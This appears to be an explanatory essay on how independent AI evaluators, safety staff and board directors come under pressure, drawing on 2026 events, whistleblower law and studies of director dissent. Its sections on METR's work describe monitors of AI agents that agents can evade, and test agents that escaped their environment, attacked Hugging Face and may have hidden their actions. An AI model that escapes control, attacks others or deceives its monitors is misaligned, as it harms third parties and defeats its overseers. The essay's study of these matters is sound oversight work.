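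When a client withholds evidence, it is accepted practice for auditors to qualify their opinion or refuse to give one. Brundage and colleagues similarly want AI auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses access without good reason. This only works if readers expect a full report and notice when they don't get one.

### Hard to replace but easy to do without

An AI developer can credibly threaten to switch evaluators only if it can find a replacement with the same skills. This may be hard because evaluators are small and specialised. Apollo Research, which has about 15 to 20 staff, focuses on whether models deceive people, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on what happens inside a model.

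Evaluators also have other work to do, which makes any one developer less valuable to them. Brundage and colleagues say evaluators already have to choose between possible assessments, partly by how risky the system is and how much they expect to learn. But public models may be a poor substitute for an evaluator that specialises in examining unreleased ones.

The shortage of evaluators protects them from removal only if the developer needs one, and a developer that uses evaluators voluntarily can do without them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments should require audits when they buy AI systems, and they expect insurers to offer better terms for audited models. Either change would make it more expensive for a developer to go without an evaluator.

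They also want many more evaluators, partly so that the field doesn't rely on the same few. This could make a developer's threat to switch evaluators more credible, as Newton and colleagues' evidence on competition between auditors suggests. Brundage and colleagues hope that standard contracts will stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. Such contracts could give every evaluator the same access and right to publish, but some evaluators could still be stricter than others.

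### Loose standards and little liability

AI evaluators can seldom tell an angry client, as auditors can, that professional standards leave them no choice. Organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability, and Brundage and colleagues note that the criteria for passing or failing a model are often implicit. This strengthens the threat of removal, because another evaluator could honestly reach a milder view.

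Loose standards also make softened findings harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues give an example of what an evaluator might conclude after three weeks of testing: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." That could be true because the model is safe, or because the evaluator didn't try very hard. Whether it is true also depends on what the evaluator means by "reliably".

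The penalty for leniency is probably smaller too. Investors can sue the auditor of a failed company, but someone harmed by an AI model would find it harder to blame an evaluator that had spent a few weeks with an early version and reported mainly to the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose an AI equivalent of the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Evaluators may have more reason to fear lawsuits from the developer. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers promise not to sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed scope, because legal risk could lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. For auditors, by contrast, the fear of lawsuits is mostly a reason to be strict.

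On the other hand, most private evaluators are nonprofits, so they have no owners who profit from pleasing a developer. Many of their staff presumably took the job because they worry about AI, and would find it hard to sign a misleading report. Those motives may protect AI evaluators better than professional norms protect auditors, although they can also give evaluators a different reason to hold back.

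### METR at Anthropic

Two embedded assessments in 2026 show what terms evaluators could get. In the first, David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions.

According to METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein wrote a 26-page report, which Anthropic received in full and some METR staff received in redacted form. Most of Rein's colleagues therefore couldn't check all of his work, which limits an organisation's ability to correct an evaluator who has become too sympathetic to the developer.

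In a short public summary in March, METR said that the exercise had found several new vulnerabilities, that Anthropic had fixed some of them, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR ended by inviting other developers to get in touch about similar exercises, so it was writing for possible hosts as well as the public.

In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave less reassuring details. Rein suspected that the monitoring system still had roughly five to twenty basic flaws that agents could find and exploit. He described one method of tricking the monitor as "a pretty severe vulnerability". But he also reported that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model over time, and that the agents he tested were poor at planning attacks.

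A chilling effect can delay publication, so the two-month gap deserves some suspicion. But publishing a working attack before Anthropic had fixed the weakness could have helped someone use it, which is a good reason to wait. Anthropic fixed one of the bugs within a day. Outsiders don't know how long the other repairs took, so they can't tell whether two months was longer than necessary.

The May report covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, all four let METR publish it without needing their approval. However, METR removed some supporting context and did not mark every omission.

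### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

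OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to confirm the claim about 26 June, which was outside their scope. Their scope also excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

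The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had suggested for such investigations, such as which models were involved, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That is a reasonable question, although a company might also welcome a finding that a test designed by others was partly to blame.

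The agreement ruled out every other question, including:

- whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it had arisen in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were.

The evaluators' access within this scope improved during the work. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of individual agents' actions, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August, the evaluators proposed a much broader set, but said they would continue with the existing records if they could describe clearly what might be missing. OpenAI chose to stay with the existing records, saying the broader set would take substantial extra time to collect.

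In the draft they sent on 7 August, the evaluators warned that the records probably covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI checked, estimated that they covered roughly 30%, and invited the evaluators back to examine a larger collection. The final set of about 1,300 records came from agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the message board they had used to coordinate.

This suggests that evaluators gain some bargaining power when they can publish the limits of their access. OpenAI could either supply more records or accept a report stating how much was missing. But it may simply have needed the extra days to collect the records.

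The evaluators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and described them as forthcoming. Employees may have become more guarded since October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed staff who had worked with METR.

### Who controlled the words?

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the evaluators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that wasn't already public. It returned redactions on 12, 20 and 24 August, and the report came out on 26 August.

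Some redactions protected trade secrets but left the public report with less evidence. The private report quoted more than 100 passages in which the agents reasoned about what they were doing. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions. In response, the evaluators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These suggestions came from the company under investigation, though any author might accept similar ones from a careful reader.

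The evaluators give readers one useful safeguard by stating at the top of the report that, except where they note otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This works somewhat like the fixed wording of a going-concern opinion. If OpenAI removed an important fact, the evaluators could decline to make the statement, and readers would then know that something important was missing.

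The statement covers only redactions, not how the changes in emphasis and tone affected the report or what the evaluators might have found outside the agreed scope.

### Was it independent?

Some critics argued against calling the investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, could redact the report, and would decide whether to invite the evaluators again, yet it could still take credit for its openness. The evaluators' team was tiny and had to use AI to analyse most of the records, mainly an OpenAI model that had played a part in the incident. The evaluators could not query the main model involved, although OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

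Drawing on its author's work at the campaign group ControlAI, *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, despite claiming to be, and that their work moves the burden of proof away from the companies. If this is right, better contract terms would solve only part of the problem.

The main reply is that the evaluators published a damaging report. Their 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's account included none of the messages its agents had left for one another. The evaluators quoted such messages and passages of the agents' reasoning. If OpenAI had wanted a whitewash, it could have refused to supply the extra records or redacted far more.

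This reply is fair, but it offers little evidence about what would happen to a finding that nobody else knew about. Before the evaluators arrived, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility five days later. Suppressing the evaluators' report would have looked terrible and would not have hidden the incident.

According to Forlini, OpenAI disclosed in its own report, separate from the evaluators', that it had gone about a week without knowing of the breach and that its monitoring had been inadequate. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But because the safeguards were outside the evaluators' scope, the public has only the company's word on how serious the failure was and whether the repairs are good enough.

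### Do evaluators avoid findings that endanger access?

Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may face implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could put their future access at risk. They add that hostile press coverage of safety incidents could lead evaluators to soften their conclusions, presumably because developers blame the evaluators for the publicity.

The warning is an inference from evaluators' incentives. Brundage and colleagues don't identify an evaluator who dropped a finding for this reason or measure how often it happens. The inference is informed, since the paper's co-authors include staff from METR and Apollo Research and drew on direct experience where they lacked published sources. However, most of them did not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

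*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites a 2021 argument by Meredith Whittaker that researchers who rely on the AI industry's infrastructure face pressure even when nobody censors them. In the paper's own study of twelve African evaluation projects, groups that designed their tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent. The study assessed who had control in each project, but didn't test whether anyone had softened a result.

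A footnote in Wijk and colleagues' report provides more direct evidence. They write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. While investigating OpenAI, they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents in future. They say this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

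The evaluators deserve credit for admitting this. Their admission shows that concern about future access influenced how they wrote the report, but it doesn't show that they withheld or weakened any adverse judgment. Readers can't tell which passages would have been different without that concern.

The footnote also suggests that an evaluator may hold back because it wants to keep doing useful investigations, even if it has no interest in money. The earlier calculations about auditors leave out this motive. Suppose the evaluator hopes for four more invitations, and blunt wording would lower its chance of receiving each one from 90% to 60%. It would then expect to lose 1.2 investigations (4 × 0.3). If it thinks those investigations would do more for safety than the blunt wording, it might soften the report and believe it was right to do so.

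Professional norms give little protection against this kind of reasoning, because people who care about safety may find it especially persuasive. But if an evaluator softens each report to keep its access for the next one, the public never gets the frank assessment that was supposed to make the access worthwhile.

Evaluators can also worry about upsetting developers other than the one they are evaluating. Wijk and colleagues worried about discouraging AI developers in general. Similarly, Cowle and Rowe found that US companies seemed to avoid audit offices with a reputation for strictness. A developer that wanted to be fair to its evaluators could therefore still benefit from their fear of upsetting other developers.

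Comparing evaluators' private drafts with what they publish could reveal softening. The OpenAI investigation produced several drafts, and a trusted outsider could check whether the conclusions became milder with each round of feedback. This would miss anything the evaluators decided not to write down.

### Promises of wider access

After the OpenAI investigation, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators in again. Charnock and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside review team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops, and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed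 general support for the idea.

Amodei also proposed limits on redaction. Anthropic could remove material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This would be a clear improvement on the OpenAI investigation, where the company could redact anything that wasn't public. But "commercially sensitive" is still a flexible term, since evidence that a product is unsafe could cost the developer sales.

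Amodei's public promise makes it more embarrassing for Anthropic to shut evaluators out altogether, but it gives any particular evaluator less protection. Anthropic could replace a harsh review team with a lenient one and still host a team with ongoing access. The promise could therefore reduce the chilling effect without preventing a selection effect.

METR, RAND, SecureBio and other evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Charnock and colleagues adopt the forum's minimum conditions for independence, which are full editorial control, openness about conflicts of interest, and no significant commercial ties or rewards that depend on findings.

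The OpenAI investigation met the condition on pay, since METR took no fee and no payment depended on the result. It is less clear that the evaluators had full editorial control, because OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The evaluators kept the right to tell readers if a redaction mattered.

Conflicts of interest may be a problem because many experts in advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. Former employees of private companies may not be able to sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer they judge, and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

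The rule against rewards that depend on findings also doesn't cover the most important reward, which is being invited back. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to write a favourable report without being paid for it, and banning bonuses does little to change that.

Shared conditions should still help, because evaluators who all refuse to work without editorial control are harder to play off against one another. But the Forum can't bind organisations that don't belong to it, so a consultancy that wanted to enter the market could offer a developer easier terms.

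In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues described the two chief executives' statements as commitments and set out the terms that developers and evaluators still needed to agree on. The wording of the contracts will matter more than the announcements, especially on whether any particular evaluator is guaranteed access for a fixed period.

It is hard to find out whether a developer has ever dropped an evaluator over an adverse report, because most contracts are confidential, although OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts for pre-release testing. METR's public record allows a partial check. After METR's critical report in May, OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and METR published a summary on 26 June. The invitation to investigate the Hugging Face attack came a month later.

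OpenAI evidently didn't cut METR off over the May report. But METR is among the best-known evaluators, so its disappearance would attract attention. A developer could drop a smaller one with far less notice. A list of dropped evaluators would also omit those that a developer never invited because it expected them to be harsh. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that developers may be more willing to arrange one-off assessments when they expect good results.

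## Does dismissing AI safety staff silence the others?

Outside evaluators need help from a developer's staff, who know where the records are and how the systems work. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak was the main technical contact during METR's investigation at the company. About five weeks after the evaluators published their report, OpenAI dismissed him and two other members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns.

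### The October 2026 dismissals

Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. He says OpenAI told him in a meeting, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

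Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published on 8 October, that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They say she later opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

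Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested whether OpenAI's models behaved as intended and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He was trying to get several developers to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

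OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also described to Forlini a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. That conflicts with Korbak's account of the meeting.

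OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders don't know what information the three supposedly mishandled or which rules they supposedly broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company could have had a genuine security reason to act and a reason to withhold the details.

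The three deny leaking the September story in The Information, a technology news site, about a kind of model that is harder to monitor. They point out that the story undermined their own work. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but they say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

According to reports from later that month, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt that used disappearing messages. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

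Security-minded people often use disappearing messages for innocent conversations, though doing so looks suspicious. Deletion also destroys evidence that could settle whether the researchers passed on secrets, so OpenAI can't easily use the messages to prove it and the researchers can't use them to disprove it. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

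On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies.

### Are their colleagues afraid?

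Dismissing an overseer for a good reason can still frighten others. Whether it does depends on what the remaining staff believe about the reason, and OpenAI has given them little information.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that messages inside and outside the company about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang warned in her own statement that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. All three had worked closely with people who would know whether staff were afraid. But they were also defending their reputations, and had left the company by the time they described the mood there. Their letter doesn't identify anyone who dropped a concern or softened a finding.

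Some staff did speak publicly around that time. David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's safety systems team, announced his resignation in an Atlantic essay on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

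Robinson's essay is weak evidence that current staff feel free to speak. Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying he had left the week before, so he had no job there to lose when the essay appeared. He probably also decided to write it before he knew about the dismissals, since he left at about the time they happened.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is more useful because it came out almost two months later. In it, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies described fears that the companies' unreleased models were too hard to control. Employees told Mills they worried that executives would choose profits over safety.

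The dismissals did not silence everyone, but Mills's sources spoke anonymously, and it isn't clear how many worked at OpenAI. Employees usually ask for anonymity when they discuss secret products with a journalist, and might have done so before October too, so the sources' anonymity isn't necessarily a sign of fear.

Talking to a reporter also differs from making an adverse judgment at work. A researcher might tell Axios in confidence that a model is dangerous, then choose gentler words in a launch review with their name on it. The launch review probably matters more for safety, because it is supposed to inform the decision whether to release the model.

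Even frank warnings may achieve little. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. Staff who remember that exchange might stop raising concerns because they expect no action rather than fear dismissal, and outsiders could not tell which reason explained their silence.

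### What would show a chilling effect?

Counting safety concerns before and after the dismissals could help show whether the remaining staff were silenced, but the change would need to be compared with that at another developer. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI's safety staff raised 40 concerns a month before the dismissals and 28 afterwards, while Anthropic's raised 30 and then 33. At Anthropic's 10% growth rate, OpenAI's total would have reached 44, so the shortfall is 16 concerns a month.

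That shortfall might still have another cause. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. With fewer experiments running, staff would have fewer problems to report. A researcher could partly allow for this by counting concerns raised per test, and by checking whether reports fell most among staff who deal with outside evaluators, since they have the most reason to see themselves in Korbak's position.

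Evaluators could also compare new interviews with earlier ones. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in August and found them forthcoming. If evaluators return and ask similar questions, they could record how often staff decline to answer, ask for a lawyer or manager to be present, or refer them to someone else. New rules about who may speak could also cause this behaviour, so the evaluators would need to know what OpenAI had told its staff.

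Petitions are a rough public measure of how willing staff are to speak up. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed one called Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak and colleagues. A sharp fall in signatures on a similar, later petition would suggest that people had become more cautious. But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person in a meeting to object, so a steady number would be only mildly reassuring.

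For now, the best evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI is the researchers' letter, which is second-hand. If there is one, it is most likely on informal contact with outside evaluators, since at least one of the three says he lost his job over such contact. The evidence that staff now soften their internal assessments is much weaker.

### Why unclear rules can deter more than strict ones

The researchers wrote in their letter that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still writing its procedures during it. OpenAI replied that its policies were clear. Both could be right, because a company can have a clear general ban on sharing sensitive information without having decided what its staff may tell an invited investigator.

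If a strict rule forbids staff from sending documents to an evaluator without written approval, they know they can still discuss the documents by phone. An unclear rule leaves them unsure what is allowed, so cautious people avoid anything that might break it.

Suppose there are ten kinds of contact with an evaluator, such as explaining a chart or suggesting which records to request. A strict rule forbids four of them, so staff can safely do the other six. Under an unclear rule, managers would punish only two of the ten, but nobody knows which two, so each kind has a 20% chance of breaking the rule. If managers catch one in ten violations, and dismissal would cost the employee $500,000 in pay and shares, each kind of contact has an expected cost of $10,000 (20% × 10% × $500,000).

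The employee gains little personally from helping the evaluator, so they may avoid all ten. The unclear rule would then prevent more contact than the strict one, even though managers object to less of it.

Staff may not worry about an unclear rule until someone is punished under it. Before October, OpenAI's staff could judge what was acceptable by what their colleagues did. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

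Unclear rules also make retaliation easier. If most of a team has shared something that might count as sensitive, a manager who wants to remove a critic can investigate only that person and find a real violation. But a vague rule doesn't by itself prove that the company retaliated against a dismissed critic. Knowing whether the company had punished others for similar conduct would help show whether it did.

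The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules could still be too restrictive. A written ban on all contact, for example, would silence staff completely, but evaluators and lawmakers could at least read it and object.

### Earlier cases

Disputes over why a safety researcher lost their job go back several years. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left after Google asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She had set conditions for agreeing and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Two months later, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules, including by moving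 confidential documents outside the company.

OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. He also said the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

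A month later, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Sam Altman said the company had never actually taken back anyone's shares. But staff who signed could not know that it never would, so the threat could still keep them quiet.

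Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect". He also described a wave of resignations among the company's safety researchers. If the most critical people were the ones who left, the remaining staff would also have been less critical on average.

In early 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO, a US radio station, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false".

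In most of these cases, the company gave a reason unrelated to the employee's views on safety, and the employee disputed it. That pattern might make current staff suspicious of the next explanation. But it doesn't show that the companies' reasons were false, because undisputed dismissals rarely make the news. Critics can also break rules, and they may be more likely to share information when they think their managers are hiding a danger.

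### What happens to employees who report wrongdoing?

Researchers have measured retaliation better in other industries. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, more than auditors or the SEC. Among the employees the researchers could name, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure, or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

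That figure probably overstates the risk of reporting an ordinary concern. The cases were large public scandals in which managers had a lot to lose. Employees who suffered retaliation may have been more willing to give their names, because they had less left to protect. The figure also relies on the employees' own accounts. Still, it comes from serious disclosures, which are the kind that matter most in AI safety.

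Money can offset some of the risk. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money the government recovers. These rewards are common in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many employees outside healthcare know about frauds and keep quiet.

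*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested the fear of losing a job more directly by looking at US states that raised their unemployment benefits. Losing a job became less costly in those states, but workplaces had not become more dangerous. Employees still made more complaints to the government about workplace safety, which implies that fear of dismissal had kept some of them quiet.

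This is close to the test that researchers have lacked for auditors, because it changes the cost of removal and little else. It may not apply as well to AI developers. Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to a researcher with millions of dollars in company shares, although that researcher could also find another job more easily than most factory workers. Protection for AI staff would have to cover their shares as well as their salary.

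### What state laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 both forbid large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff. Illinois copied much of its version from California, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Similar protections took effect in Connecticut on 1 October 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To qualify, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.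 Many useful warnings, such as a report that a monitoring system misses some attacks, might not qualify.

| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rules take effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Protected recipients outside the company | State attorney general, federal authorities | The same, plus the state emergency management agency |
| Protected recipients inside the company | Managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem | The same |
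| Private outside evaluators | Not included | Not included |
| Can a dismissed employee sue under the law? | Yes | No |

California's version is considerably stronger because employees can sue. They can ask a court for an order against the developer and recover legal fees. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps when a company cites a rule violation as its reason, because the employee doesn't have to prove that the violation was invented.

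Illinois's SB 315 bans retaliation but leaves it off the list of violations that carry a civil penalty, and it creates no right for employees to sue. An employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in place.

Both states also require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. In Illinois, the developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those the report accuses. Anonymity may protect staff better than a right to sue after dismissal, though on a small team the details of a report can reveal who wrote it.

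Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect people who report AI security weaknesses or legal violations to federal officials, Congress or their own managers, and would let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. In October 2026, the House Democrats were still asking OpenAI to promise voluntarily not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

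### Would these laws cover contact with an approved evaluator?

A developer might dismiss an employee whose job is to help an outside evaluator because the employee told the evaluator too much. The employee would probably count as covered in California or Illinois, since the work involves assessing serious risks. But the protection would most likely fail because neither law lists private evaluators among the protected recipients of disclosures. Even an evaluator who works in the developer's office is not the employee's manager or colleague.

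Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, made the same point about California after the OpenAI dismissals. Nolan reports that Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock said he would wait for more facts before concluding that OpenAI had been right to fire the three.

The employee might instead be protected if they had also told their manager that the developer was endangering the public. They could then argue that the developer dismissed them for that report and used their conversation with the evaluator as a pretext. According to the letter, Balesni had checked with his managers, but a routine update to a manager is not necessarily a report of catastrophic danger. An employee who helps with an investigation may also spend most of that time explaining records, without making any allegation.

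Protecting every disclosure to an AI safety group would be risky, because almost anyone could start one and a developer needs to keep dangerous or valuable information from rivals and foreign governments. A narrower rule could protect only disclosures to evaluators the developer has formally engaged, and only information within the agreed scope. This would put the developer's trade secrets at little extra risk, since it would already have decided to trust those evaluators.

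Developers and evaluators could put this in their contracts without waiting for a new law. The developer would name the staff who may speak to the evaluator, list what they may share, and promise not to punish honest answers within those limits. If the developer later accused someone of exceeding the limits, an outside arbitrator could review the evidence privately. A dismissed employee might struggle to enforce a promise made only to the evaluator, so the contract should give that employee the right to bring a claim.

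## Do board members who object lose their seats?

Unlike evaluators and safety researchers, directors can dismiss the chief executive they judge, but they can also lose their own seats. Independent audit committee members, for example, left more often after their company dismissed its auditor. To test whether directors who object lose their seats, researchers need to know who objected. Companies in most countries keep board votes private, but China is an exception.

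### Counting objections in China

Since 2004, companies listed in China have had to publish the name of any independent director who votes against a proposal or abstains, along with the director's reasons. The company's managers or large shareholders usually nominate these directors, who can serve at most two three-year terms.

*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers these votes from 2004 to 2012. Independent directors dissented in about 0.6% of board meetings. At that rate, an average company, with 7.4 meetings a year, would see a dissenting vote about once in 22 years. Only 5.9% of independent directors ever dissented, and 92% of the proposals they opposed passed anyway.

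Some directors probably objected before the vote, and managers then changed or dropped the proposal. Companies had good reason to avoid open dissent. It almost always led the markets regulator to investigate, and share prices fell by 2% to 2.6% around its announcement. Public votes therefore undercount objections, and the ones they miss may include the most successful.

Directors were more willing to dissent when they could not be reappointed. Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain the result. On proposals that split the independent directors, an average of 34% dissented. Directors in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second and final term, and industry experience did not account for the gap. Similarly, Italian auditors approved more cautious accounts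 in their last permitted term.

Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that directors made 27% of their objections within 60 days of their own departure or the board chair's, though these periods made up only 4% of their time on the board. They objected about nine times as often per day in these periods as at other times.

Part of that result could arise because companies quickly push out directors who object. Their objections would then fall within 60 days of a departure, even if they had not expected to leave. But quick removals cannot explain why Ma and Khanna also found more dissent once the chair who had appointed the director was gone. In the published version (2015), they argue that directors feel indebted to the person who gave them the seat and support that person in return. Trouble at a company may also both lead to the chair's departure and give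 directors more to object to, so gratitude may not be the whole explanation.

### What happened to the objectors?

*Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2018) found, as Jiang and colleagues did, that directors who objected were more likely to lose their seats. It used a different record, the formal opinions that independent directors must publish on major decisions.

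| | Directors who objected | Directors who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reappointed (Jiang and colleagues) | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| Left before their term ended (Jiang and colleagues) | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Still on the board two years later (Du and colleagues) | 45.7% | 58.4% |

Some objectors may have left because they no longer wanted to work with the company. Jiang and colleagues checked whether objectors were giving up board work altogether, and found that those with several directorships lost no more of their other seats than their fellow directors did. That makes a general withdrawal unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that objectors chose to leave the one company. Their higher risk of leaving early was significant only among younger and less well-known directors.

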